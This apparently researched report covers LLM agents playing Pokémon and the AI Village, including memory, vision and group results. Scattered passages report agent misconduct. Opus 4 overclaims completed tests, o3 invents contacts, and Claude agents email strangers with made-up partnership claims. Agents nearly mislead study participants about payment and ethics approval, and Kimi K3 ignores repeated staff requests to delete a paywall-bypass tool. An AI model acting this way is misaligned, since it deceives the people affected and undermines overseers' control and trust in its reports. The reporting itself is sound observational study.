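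If these observations are accurate, Opus 4.6 must have noticed the switches, but it may not have seen them clearly. A model that gets only a vague impression of an odd patch of floor has good reason to keep changing its mind about what the patch is, and better vision might have settled the question without any improvement in strategy. Asking Opus 4.6 to tell a switch from an ordinary item in an enlarged picture of the two side by side would have helped show whether the problem was its vision or its strategy.

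The success of Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the question either, because more than its vision had changed. By chance, none of its Pokémon knew Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Earlier Claudes had used Dig when they got frustrated, which reset the boulders and erased their progress. Opus 4.7 was also quicker to try something else when an approach failed.

Opus 4.7 still struggled with the puzzles when it could see the switch. In one, its notes and screenshots both showed that the switch was to the left, but it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Elsewhere it could see cuttable trees but didn't always realise that it could cut them. In the Rocket Hideout, it could read the directions of the arrows only after enlarging them. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. It left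 to do other things and solved the problem on a later visit. The viewer who recorded this pointed out that most people would notice that a conveyor belt made no sense in that position.

Opus 4.7 showed one clear gain in spatial reasoning over Opus 4.5. Trainers in Pokémon start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight. Opus 4.5 never worked this out and treated the fights as more or less random, while Opus 4.7 understood the rule and could walk around trainers it saw on the screen.

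### Positions, distances and walls

The same weaknesses appeared outside the streams. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which agents raced through the start of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series. The agents had trouble working out where they were, judging how many moves it would take to get somewhere, and recognising the place or object they were meant to reach. One team dealt with the recognition problem by giving its agent reference pictures of important buildings that look much like those around them, such as a professor's laboratory.

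Karten and colleagues compare the underlying problem to simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) in robotics. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to draw a map while tracking its position on it, and each new observation corrects both. A language model has no built-in equivalent. Unless the harness keeps a map, the model has to reconstruct its position from the latest screenshot and whatever text it has saved, so a misjudged distance can make it misplace everything else.

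Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. In announcing Gemini 3 Pro, Google described it as a leap from simple recognition to "true visual and spatial reasoning." When Zhang had it play Pokémon Crystal alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reasoned better, but visual errors were still one of the main causes of failure.

Small, blocky graphics are not the only cause of this problem. *PokeGym* (2026) tested models in a three-dimensional Pokémon game, and some tried to walk to places visible on the far side of a barrier. They had identified the open ground correctly but hadn't checked whether they could reach it.

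Photographs are even better evidence of this, because models read them best. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), agents explore real places through images and try to work out where they are or find their way somewhere. The researchers sorted 865 failed attempts by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In the navigation task, 60% of the failures involved poor reasoning about the route and 35% involved misreading an image. Models did most of the sorting, after people had labelled 160 cases as examples, so the percentages deserve some caution. But bad navigation was the most common cause in every type of task.

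### Playing from screenshots alone

The overlays and text maps make it hard to tell how well a model could play from screenshots alone. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic called its best model yet for visual tasks, had none of these aids in its FireRed run. Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan, built a similar harness and published the full logs, which show much more about how the model used the screen. Each turn, Fable 5 received only a double-size screenshot and its own notes.

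In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports that Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns. It read dialogue in the small, low-resolution Chinese characters of a fan translation, and it handled shops, menus and battles. A year earlier, leading models could barely leave a bedroom even with every wall marked in red. Recognition was no longer the main obstacle, at least on this kind of screen.

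Fable 5 still found many walls by walking into them. Early on it bumped into a ledge, tried spots along it until it found a gap, and wrote in its notes that ledges only work downward. It never had trouble with ledges again in that run. In a later game, which Hu describes in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, its notes included the rule that if the screenshot hasn't changed after a few presses, something is in the way. This method makes up for a good deal of uncertainty about which squares are passable.

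The model also benefited greatly from knowledge of the game from its training, including which town came next and whom to see there, so it rarely had to find a destination by exploring. Hu tried the same setup on Pokémon Crystal, which Fable 5 could recall in much less detail, and it failed to get across one early route in 763 turns and three attempts. Hu concluded that the model's fluency depended on recall rather than vision, since its vision was the same in both games. However, Crystal was made for an older console and has coarser graphics than FireRed, which may also explain some of the difference.

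For a better test, Hu used a fan-made game from January 2026 that was too new and obscure for the model to have memorised. *The Brave Wanderer* compares 2,000 turns of this game with 2,000 turns of FireRed. Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the fan-made game and wrote the word "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed. It also wrote about 80% more text, but even allowing for this, it reported being blocked nearly twice as often. Hu acknowledges that the new game's mazes were harder, so the lack of memorised knowledge can't account for the whole difference.

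One episode from that run involves recognition, attention and spatial reasoning. At turn 456, Fable 5 stood in front of a building with a red roof, correctly described it as looking like a Pokémon Center, and walked on because it was searching for a warehouse. At turn 1,570 it received a task to find a cook in that same Pokémon Center. It wrote the task down and went back to the base where it had started the game. By then it was recording the rooms and moving floor pads inside a building in a map shorthand it had invented. At turn 1,968, shortly before the run ended, its notes still listed an unexplored staircase that might lead to the town.

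## Memory over thousands of steps

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 with the same weights it had at the start. Weights are the numbers inside a language model that determine how it responds to text. Training sets them, and playing a game doesn't change them. Unlike a person, a model crossing the same cave for the tenth time can use the route from earlier crossings only if its prompt describes that route.

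An agent therefore has to rely on its context, summaries and notes. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that agents can extend as they work. An agent can store a corrected assumption as a fact and turn a useful calculation into a small program that it can run again, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights.

### What gets lost along the way

The model first loses information when it puts what it sees into words. Qingze Hu's harness for Claude Fable 5 has the model write a summary every 20 turns and then deletes the full record, including screenshots, so anything the model saw but didn't describe is lost. A similar loss probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6 still didn't remember what an item on the ground looks like when it reached Victory Road.

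The summary leaves things out. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this kind of summarising "compaction" and warns that an overly aggressive summary drops details whose importance only becomes clear later. Pokémon has many such details. Gemini's harness also condensed its old summaries, so the model relied on a summary of summaries for anything early in the game.

Agents keep notes to protect important facts from all this, but they often update those notes by rewriting them, and each rewrite can leave something out. Hu traced one such loss in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was playing FireRed and had to collect a parcel from a shop and deliver it to Professor Oak. It delivered the parcel at 21:02 and recorded this in its notes. Sixteen minutes later it rewrote the notes, dropped that line and copied back in the old goal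 of getting the parcel.

After summaries replaced the turns in which Kimi made the delivery, the notes were its only record of having done so. Kimi walked back to the starting town to redo the errand and went in circles for about 470 turns. Along the way, a level 5 Pidgey, one of the weakest creatures in the game, knocked out Kimi's whole team.

Hu suspected the instructions, which told the model to keep its notes compact and update them whenever something important changed. This encouraged constant rewriting. Hu replaced them with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and a warning that the model would forget anything it left out. In a second run of 2,000 turns, Kimi rewrote its notes 69 times instead of 160, and the average version grew from about 700 characters to about 2,000. This time it noted that it had the parcel, moved on to the next goal after the delivery and never repeated the errand.

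Fewer rewrites could help because each one risks losing facts. A fact with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 rewrites and a 20% chance of surviving 160. In practice the chance varies from fact to fact, and a model will probably copy the important ones more reliably, but even careful copying loses a lot over that many rewrites. Hu's comparison is only weak evidence that fewer rewrites help, because it had one run under each set of instructions and the runs used different starter Pokémon. The longer notes also cost more because the harness includes them in every prompt, and the bill rose from $16.60 to $22.85.

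### How many steps fit in a context window

How often an agent has to summarise depends on the size of its context window and how much each step adds. If the window holds W tokens, the instructions and tools take up F, and each step adds s, then the agent can take (W − F) / s steps before it has to summarise. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports that a typical turn by Fable 5 added about 1,071 tokens with a very lean harness. Claude's early harness added more game data, and the model often wrote several paragraphs of reasoning, so 3,000 tokens per step may be closer for the stream.

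The table uses both figures and assumes that F is 10,000. Claude's window was 200,000 tokens in early 2025. By March 2026, as Willison noted, a one-million-token window was generally available for Opus 4.6. The two run lengths come from actual runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's second run ended at 35,000 steps, and Opus 4.5 had taken about 230,000 steps by the time it was stuck in Victory Road.

| Context window (tokens) | Tokens per step | Steps that fit | Windows filled in 35,000 steps | Windows filled in 230,000 steps |
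|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,071 | 180 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 200,000 | 3,000 | 63 | 550 | 3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,071 | 920 | 38 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 330 | 110 | 700 |

Even on the most generous assumptions, a run as long as Opus 4.5's would fill a million-token window about 250 times. Claude's early harness summarised about every 30 actions, well before the window was full, so a run of 35,000 actions involved nearly 1,200 summaries.

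### Why harnesses don't fill the window

Two reasons to summarise early are that long prompts cost more and that models use long contexts badly. Anthropic's post on context engineering describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as its context grows. According to the post, one cause is that a model relates every token to every other token, so n tokens make n² pairs. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens multiplies the pairs by 100. The other cause is that models see more short texts than long ones in training, so they get less practice with long ones.

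Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in more than a million tokens, but its test scores fell long before that limit. In one test, MRCR, the model must find the right one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. Gemini scored 58% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% on texts of a million.

Gemini had a different problem in the Pokémon stream. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google described this as anecdotal, and nobody published a count. It is plausible, though, because language models learn by continuing text, and the most natural continuation of a long record of failed attempts at a maze may be another attempt of the same kind.

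Forgetting may help an agent. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a feature that clears old tool results when an agent's context is nearly full but keeps the rest of the conversation. This suits Pokémon because most screenshots are out of date within a few steps, although a small number matter much later.

### Deleted notes in Mt. Moon

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet's second run, Hershey's team gave it a new memory system. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post written during the third run, Claude now had short-term and long-term text files that it could edit, store and archive. Its navigation improved.

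Then, after about a day in Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle, so the game sent it back to a Pokémon Center before the cave. Claude wrongly concluded that it had already beaten Mt. Moon and deleted all its notes on the routes through the cave.

Deleting the notes would have been reasonable if Claude had been right that it had finished the cave, since they would then only have taken up space. A harness that kept deleted files for a while would have limited the damage, but Claude would still have had to realise that it needed them.

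The post attributes the episode to a failure of executive function, meaning the ability to set priorities, keep several goals in mind and stay aware of what is going on. It quotes a regular viewer who thought the better memory system had exposed this weakness. A commenter guessed instead that Claude's executive function might be at or above human level, but that its memory, especially for what it had seen, was worse than a six-year-old's. The deleted notes fit either view. Claude made a rash decision, but a player who clearly remembered losing a battle a moment earlier would have had no reason to think the cave was behind it.

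Claude 3.7 also made little use of the notes it kept. It wrote them diligently, and the harness put them in every prompt, but it only occasionally acted on them. Viewers liked to guess whether it would read its notes this time, and which part. More storage would not have fixed the problem, because Claude also showed little sign of recalling anything older than the last few messages, even though much of that material was still in its context.

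### The Safari Zone and the Cinnabar Mansion

Later models were much better at keeping notes. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* recounts Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps of play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories, including one of lessons from its own failures. Opus 4.6 could also see the screen better, so the files alone don't explain the badges.

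Opus 4.5 could usually keep track of the past 15 minutes or so, mention recent events and avoid obstacles it had already run into. If it did something once and wrote down how, it could generally do it again. This made ordinary travel much faster.

Viewers had expected the Safari Zone to be a serious barrier. Each paid visit allows only 500 footsteps, so an agent has to remember which parts it has already searched. Opus 4.5 kept fairly disciplined notes, searched the park systematically and got Surf after about 8,000 reasoning steps. When it returned much later for the gold teeth it had left behind, it used its notes to reach them quickly.

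Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 17 attempts to get both Surf and Strength in its first run and five in its second. Its harness drew the map, so its success is weaker evidence of an ability to keep its own records.

Opus 4.5 then spent about 112,000 steps in the ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island, roughly half of all the steps it had taken by the time it was in Victory Road. It could not work out how the mansion's switches related to the barriers, and it kept making mistakes and writing them down. It found the Secret Key after months of searching, and the viewer who chronicled the run thought this looked more like luck than an achievement.

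The paths in the Safari Zone never change, so a correct note about them stays correct, but in the mansion, a note that a barrier is open becomes false the next time Claude presses a switch. Claude therefore had to record the state of the switches along with every route and update it after every press. If it missed one update, any conclusion it drew from that entry could be wrong. Weak vision probably made this worse, because Claude could only catch a wrong entry by seeing that a barrier wasn't where it expected.

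Opus 4.7 kept good enough notes on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road to solve each one again several times, although it didn't need to. After a close loss to the rival in the last battle of the game, it remembered to buy healing items, and in the rematch it remembered having one that could revive a defeated Pokémon.

The stored screenshots kept visual details that a written description would have lost. They helped in small ways, as with the misidentified Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, but they were probably not the reason Claude got through the game.

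### Memory in the AI Village

The agents in the AI Village have no fixed map to learn, and their work changes completely every week or so, but their memory still has to carry over. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the harness prompts an agent to consolidate its memory about every 40 actions. The agent writes down what to keep from its current context, and the harness appends this to the agent's existing memory. The agent then starts a new session with only the updated memory and the latest events in the Village.

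Adding to the end of the memory is safer than rewriting it, because the old entries stay unchanged. But the memory eventually gets too long, and the agent has to rewrite it to shorten it. The organisers encourage agents to keep as much as they can, and the harness rejects a rewrite that is far too short.

Agents still forget things. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. Another agent may remind it, or it may come across its own work in a shared code repository. It can also ask a question about a range of dates, and a second AI reads the full chat transcript from that period and answers. This works only if the agent realises there is something to look for, and an agent that has forgotten its Twitter account doesn't know that.

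Agents seldom leave the Village. Those that do usually leave because the company that made the model shuts it down, though the organisers have occasionally retired agents that couldn't use the harness or kept disrupting the others. An agent's memory is text stored outside the model, so a retired agent could in principle return and pick up where it left off, if somebody has kept the text and the company still runs the model. A newer model could also read the text, but it might interpret it quite differently.

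On 25 May 2026 the organisers gave the agents a day to improve their own memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) includes an account of the day by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a warning that it may contain mistakes. Many agents settled on keeping a short internal memory, mainly of where to look, and moving the details into files on GitHub, a site for storing code. Opus 4.7, for instance, put seven rules in a file to read at the start of every session and the stories behind them in another file to open when needed.

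The agents also figured out how their memory limits worked. When Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, the harness rejected the change with an error message giving a minimum of 7,500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier saved a memory below that minimum, because the minimum applies only when an agent has to rewrite a memory that has grown too long.

The week before, Opus 4.7 had sent another agent the same feedback twice, although its memory contained a rule to check for its own earlier messages first. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 had the same concern and wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages and makes an agent fill in a short form before it sends anything. The script checks for duplicates whether or not the agent is thinking about them, but the agent still has to remember to use it.

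AI Digest noted that the agents spent many actions building memory systems rather than using them for actual work. The goal lasted only that day, so the account doesn't show whether the new systems helped with anything else.

### The comparison with amnesia

The viewer who chronicled Opus 4.5's run compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life. One reader called the comparison "extremely underrated" and thought that fixed weights and the lack of long-term memory were among the main reasons language models are more impressive than useful. The reader's argument was that people with this condition also struggle to hold a job, however well they reason.

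Much of the comparison fits. Claude keeps what it learned before the run, including a great deal about Pokémon, but forms no permanent memories during it, so it depends completely on its notes. A good note can let it cross an area almost as well as a person would, but a single wrong one can delay it for days.

Unlike Claude, many people with amnesia can still get better at a physical skill through practice, even if they don't remember practising. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalled playing games as a child without being able to read the English text. Moving around soon became automatic, which made the real difficulty obvious. Claude has to think as much about walking on the ten-thousandth step as on the first. A written routine can shorten that work, but Claude has to read and apply it each time.

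Claude has an exact record of its latest steps, including every coordinate and line of dialogue, which no human memory provides. But it may overlook what is in that record, and the harness replaces the record with a summary all at once.

### Whether better notes are enough

Anthropic's post on context engineering argues that notes make strategies possible that the context window alone could not support. As an example, it describes Claude playing Pokémon, keeping exact tallies over thousands of steps, such as how many levels a Pikachu has gained towards a target, and continuing hours of training after its context has been cleared. The completed games support this argument, since Opus 4.7 finished Red and Fable 5 finished FireRed without any change to their weights during play.

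But notes don't work well for everything an agent needs to learn. It is hard to describe a floor switch well enough for a later reader to recognise one, and a written rule has no effect if the agent doesn't apply it. Stored programs and pictures partly solve both problems.

Wrong entries are harder to deal with. In Hu's second run, Kimi mistook some roadside trees for steps it could climb, and wrote in its notes that this was hard-won knowledge it should not recheck. It then held to this belief whatever the screen showed. The new instructions had made Kimi less likely to lose facts from its notes, whether true or false. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a remedy for agents whose weights stay fixed. Its harness adds new experience to memory and also revises old entries according to how well they worked when the agent used them. Kimi's belief about the trees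 would be a good test of this method, because the agent would have to trace a long series of failures to one confident line in its notes.

How much an agent gains from notes also depends on its weights. Anthropic reported that when its models played Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, access to memory files improved Fable 5's results three times more than Opus 4.8's. Claude 3.7 had notes in every prompt and often ignored them, while Opus 4.5 followed its own for long stretches. The newer models had become better at writing and using notes before they started playing, so their success is not evidence that notes can replace learning in the weights.

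None of the Claude, Gemini or GPT streams trained a model on its own play partway through a game, so they offer no direct comparison between keeping notes and training. *Prime Agent* suggests a way to combine the two, by using the record of what an agent did as training data for later models. A lesson that one agent had to keep in its notes could then become part of its successor's weights.

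## The AI Village: goals, computers and results

The agents in the AI Village work on the open internet towards goals such as "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". Between April and December 2025, the organisers set 16 goals for 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Pokémon has badges that mark the player's progress, but the Village agents have to decide for themselves what progress would look like. Their mistakes can also reach strangers by email, whereas a bad decision in Pokémon affects nobody else.

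Tekofsky's review of that year is the fullest account of the results. AI Digest also keeps a timeline of the goals, but Claude models write its summaries, which come with a warning that they may contain errors. In July 2025, for instance, the agents designed their own benchmark, and Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests. The timeline repeats the figure as fact, but Tekofsky reports that Opus 4 had completed only a fraction of them.

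### Computers, accounts and hours

Each agent has a Linux computer, on which it can install any program, and a Google Workspace account with email and shared documents. Some agents have used these accounts to join Twitter, Substack (a newsletter site) and Printful (which prints merchandise to order). By 2026 the agents also had GitHub accounts and could put websites with databases online.

The organisers set a goal by posting a message in the agents' shared chat and adding a reminder to every agent's prompt. In 2025 they set a new goal every one to four weeks, although the first two each took more than a month. The agents worked two hours every weekday at first. According to AI Digest's timeline, this increased to three hours on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. Binksmith said they were still working four hours a day in June 2026, when the Village cost about $10,000 a month to run.

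The harness is nearly the same for every model. Gemini agents get two extra reminders, to look up a button's exact position before clicking it and to take only one action at a time, because they kept making mistakes with both. DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined in late 2025, can't process images, so it types commands instead of using a mouse and sometimes asks another agent to click for it. xAI's Grok 4 couldn't write its commands in the required format, and the organisers retired it after about ten weeks.

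The organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to see whether a better harness would improve the models' performance. Over four months they noticed no major difference between the two copies. They were relying on impressions rather than measurements, but they would probably have noticed a large difference in that time.

### With viewers in the chat

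During the first goals, anyone watching could post in the agents' chat. Viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random errands and occasionally trolled them. Binksmith thinks the early agents would have got nowhere without viewers' help because they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do. The agents also kept track of which people they could trust, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview with Binksmith.

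The agents' first goal was to raise money for charity. They chose Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium, and raised $1,984 for them in 66 hours spread over 38 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in most of the money. The agents struggled with email forms and file sharing, and Reddit banned o1. They also tended to write coordination documents when they should have been looking for donors.

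Tekofsky later said that the donations came mainly from people watching the agents. The total therefore depends partly on how much viewers enjoyed the spectacle, and is weaker evidence of how well an agent could raise money from people who had never heard of it.

The second goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. It took 33 days, and the agents lost more than eight hours to a contact list that o3 had invented. Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for "Resonance", an interactive story the agents had written. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) puts the attendance at about 25 and mentions that free pizzas arrived just as the agents were trying to work out how to order some. Presumably somebody following the chat had ordered them.

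On 26 June the agents began a contest to see whose online shop could make the most profit. Some of them fell for an elaborate hoax about "surging squirrel stocks". Claude Opus 4 published many promotional articles and won with a profit of $126. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight sales by cutting its prices. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and never listed a product. Total sales were about $200. Afterwards the agents discovered that they had misunderstood Printful's interface and had been offering T-shirts in only one size.

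Tekofsky writes that the organisers closed the chat to viewers midway through this contest, but elsewhere the same review counts the $200 among the results achieved with the chat closed. Binksmith writes that the open period ended in August. Either way, viewers could talk to the agents for at least part of the contest, so the sales don't show what the agents could do without viewers.

### After the chat closed

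Binksmith explains that newer models could act on their own, and that the organisers wanted to be sure the agents had devised any strategy they saw. People could still email the agents, but the agents often didn't read the messages. Staff stepped in when the agents gave up or had technical problems they couldn't solve. By 2026, staff typically sent one message to start a goal and one to four more during the week.

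In many cases, the agents' customers and readers were still viewers. The organisers also added stronger models over the same months, so comparing results from before and after the chat closed can't isolate the effect of closing it.

In September the agents spent two weeks on an experiment with human subjects, meant to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They planned for 126 responses and recruited 39 people, an achievement given how many websites use puzzles to keep automated visitors out. But the study had no control condition, because the agents had never set up the different conditions they meant to compare. They noticed this only after collecting the data, which couldn't show whether personality affected trust. Staff also had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

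The poverty goal began on 20 October. The agents built a website to help people find out which benefits they may qualify for. Reddit blocked their attempt to promote it, so they emailed more than 50 charities and other organisations, but received no replies. They spent the last day trying to fix one wrongly indented line in a file, but couldn't upload the correction. In November they made a version of Connections, a daily word puzzle, and again spent most of their time on technical faults and a large email campaign.

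The agents had more success on Substack, where Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in a week. A newsletter suits an agent that writes well but struggles with almost all other computer tasks, and readers can choose whether to subscribe.

The agents also played a chess tournament against one another. Agents using Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, won the only games that ended in checkmate. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the tournament this way. Its result shows that it could find and operate a chess engine, but doesn't measure how well the model itself plays.

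At the end of December the agents made a digital museum of 2025. According to AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*, they produced 52 exhibits, but only six appeared on the public site, mainly because of problems with sharing permissions. By late 2025 the agents could make a website, a survey or a game fairly reliably, but they mostly failed to get other people to see what they made, as with the benefits screener and most of the museum.

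### Emails to strangers

When the organisers asked the agents to perform acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents answered viewers' requests, offered technical support and sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients regarded as spam.

A similar problem had occurred earlier, during the poverty and puzzle-game goals, when Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. Most of the messages contained made-up claims about partnerships or users.

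The organisers responded by telling the agents not to send people unsolicited messages. Later they added a rule that before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text for a member of staff to approve or refuse. The message must offer substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith says the agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to anyone who writes to them first or to contact other AI agents.

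AI Digest's summary of the second half of 2026 includes several of these decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 got permission within three minutes to tell a researcher about two duplicated rows of results in a published benchmark. Staff turned down another email to a researcher and advised the agent to write only about larger problems, and "at a much slower rate". They refused two requests from DeepSeek-V3.2 as unwelcome. The check evidently didn't stop every mass mailing, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got approval to send nearly identical messages to a dozen developers of retro games.

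Staff had less control over agents' actions that didn't involve contacting anyone. In October 2026 an organiser told Gemini 3.5 Flash to take down merchandise mocking a named academic, and it did so within hours. In November a staff member asked Kimi K3 to delete a tool it had built for getting around newspaper-style paywalls. The staff member repeated the request over several days, and the summary records no reply.

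### What the agents did to one another's work

The games contest of August 2025 is the clearest case of agents benefiting from working alongside each other. Each agent was supposed to complete as many online games as it could in a week. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and finished with higher totals than they would have reached alone. The copying spoiled the contest, because an agent that found an easy game soon lost its advantage.

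The organisers repeated the goal without a shared chat, and this time each agent stuck with the first game it tried. This suggests a weakness in how the agents explore. They could have tried several games and kept the easiest, but they switched only when someone else reported a success.

The agents also helped one another in practical ways. In October 2025 five agents put personal websites online by themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built one for Grok 4, which had spent days stuck on its own attempt. During a week devoted to giving one another "therapy", the agents reminded each other to break out of repeated failures and to check whether an apparent bug was their own mistake.

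Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software made other agents doubt their own computers. During the debate goal in September, the agents abandoned the debates to catalogue bugs, then couldn't reproduce 48% of them. Because false alarms spread between agents, an organiser had to remind them again in December that most of the faults were user error, as AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) recounts.

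Tekofsky reports that when the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. There were only a few such trials, and Tekofsky gives no scores. If the finding holds, the benefit of agents helping one another was roughly offset by the time they lost to duplicated work, long planning documents and other agents' errors. The extra agents would then have added cost and material for viewers without improving the results.

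The organisers now usually divide the agents between two chat rooms. One, called #best, has the most capable model from each leading company and the best open-source model. The other agents work in #rest. This keeps weaker models from distracting the strongest ones and lets the organisers compare the two groups.

### From an election to a cake

The goals of early 2026 were shorter, usually a week each. In January the agents elected a leader to choose what they would do. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, DeepSeek-V3.2 won a runoff after a three-way tie and had the others build a text adventure. The agents released four urgent fixes, each of which caused new faults. Their next project, a shared knowledge base, ended up on a computer they couldn't retrieve it from.

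The agents next competed to break news stories. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived on the last day, published about 50 stories drawn from government filings, and won. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of the agent, also describes its part in a role-playing game that 12 agents built together in March. The game had secret saboteurs who tried to hide jokes in the code. Opus 4.6's first six were caught almost at once because they were all about eggs. The next time, it hid an egg in the visual styling of a page, reasoning that a text search wouldn't find it.

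In February the organisers asked the agents to adopt a park and get it cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 volunteer sign-ups and the correction of several addresses that would have sent people to the wrong park. One volunteer, known online as bearsharktopus-dev, became an important ally and carried out the first documented clean-up, in Philadelphia, after reading the agents' articles. The agents hadn't planned that clean-up, but they had persuaded someone to act, which their emails to charities had never done.

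The organisers repeated the charity goal in April 2026, for about the same number of hours but with newer models. The agents supported Doctors Without Borders and raised only $510, from 17 donors. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall mainly to weaker public interest. Viewers could no longer join in through the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents produced more than in 2025, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

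They also aimed much of their campaign at other AI agents. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village, and they kept posting in the same places. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. In a forum post, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced $115 from three supporters and offered a file of campaign data for other software to read. The instruction not to send people unsolicited messages may have encouraged this focus on other agents, although Tekofsky doesn't mention it as a cause. The agents also misjudged their target for a while. AI Digest notes that the 2025 total was eight times what they had thought.

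A second live event took place in San Francisco on 13 June 2026. The four agents in #best had less than a week to prepare it, but this time they worked with Larissa Schiavo, an experienced event organiser. She offered them two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and printing, and set up the room. The agents wrote the schedule, signs and games. They caught a wrong street number before it appeared on the flyers, and Claude Fable 5 tested the materials by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help. Fable 5 was unavailable for the event itself because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US government export-control directive.

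AI Digest (2026) reports that more than 70 people said they would come to the live show and 15 did. The agents had trouble keeping pace on stage, where a pause that wouldn't matter when writing a website interrupts the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to Schiavo's opening cue because it was condensing its memory. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice, once for the same reason.

One guest held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was. The answers were a utility knife from Gemini 3.5 Flash, cloth or a strap from GPT-5.5, and a blank white rectangle from Opus 4.8. People also made a mistake, misspelling "Field" on the cake, which read "AI Village Feild Day".

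Meanwhile, the agents in #rest, whose goal was to surprise one another, had produced 253 web pages about an event they weren't attending.

Around the start of July, the agents fine-tuned an existing model to be their leader, training it further on examples they had chosen. The resulting model was "a barking simpleton", according to a post on the AI Village blog.

### Four months of separate goals

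On 6 July 2026 the organisers changed the format, giving each of 22 agents its own goal for four months. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had to help all the others succeed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on animal welfare, and Opus 4.6 tried to make as much play money as possible on the forecasting site Manifold. More agents joined as companies released new models.

The most substantial results came from Claude Opus 5, which began by making daily word puzzles. The idea of doing mathematics came from a human helper called george, who reassigned the agent one day in late July. By that evening it had disproved seven conjectures. By 6 November the total was 481, not counting 15 that it had announced and then retracted.

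Most of the work concerned graphs, meaning sets of points joined by lines. A typical conjecture states that some relationship holds for every graph of a certain kind, and a single counterexample disproves it. Computer programs generated many of the conjectures, so no mathematician had necessarily believed them. But Opus 5 also refuted a peer-reviewed theorem from 2010 and at least one conjecture that people had published in a refereed journal. This kind of goal suits the Village's agents unusually well because a short program can confirm that a counterexample works, so success doesn't depend on strangers answering emails.

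The other agents improved this work by checking it. At first they mostly downloaded Opus 5's program and reran it. In October four agents reran the program behind one result and found nothing wrong, but two others read the code and found two defects. One was that Opus 5 had claimed a statement held in both directions when it held in only one. Rerunning a program repeats any mistake in its logic, so the four agents' agreement was little evidence that the result was correct. Opus 5 reached this conclusion itself and began to label such reruns "determinism checks, not independent verification."

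GPT-6.1 Terra was especially good at this kind of review. It refuted one claim with a ring of four points, which Opus 5 had missed because its search started at graphs with five points. On the last day, Opus 5 finished checking 748,592,936 graphs with 14 points to show that a certain counterexample needed at least 15. Within two minutes, Terra noticed that the program never checked whether the software producing the graphs had finished properly. Opus 5 fixed this in a few minutes, and Terra repeated the whole search without finding a problem. Reviewing each other's work this way was a much better use of several agents than most of the group work of 2025, probably because each reviewer had a specific claim to try to refute.

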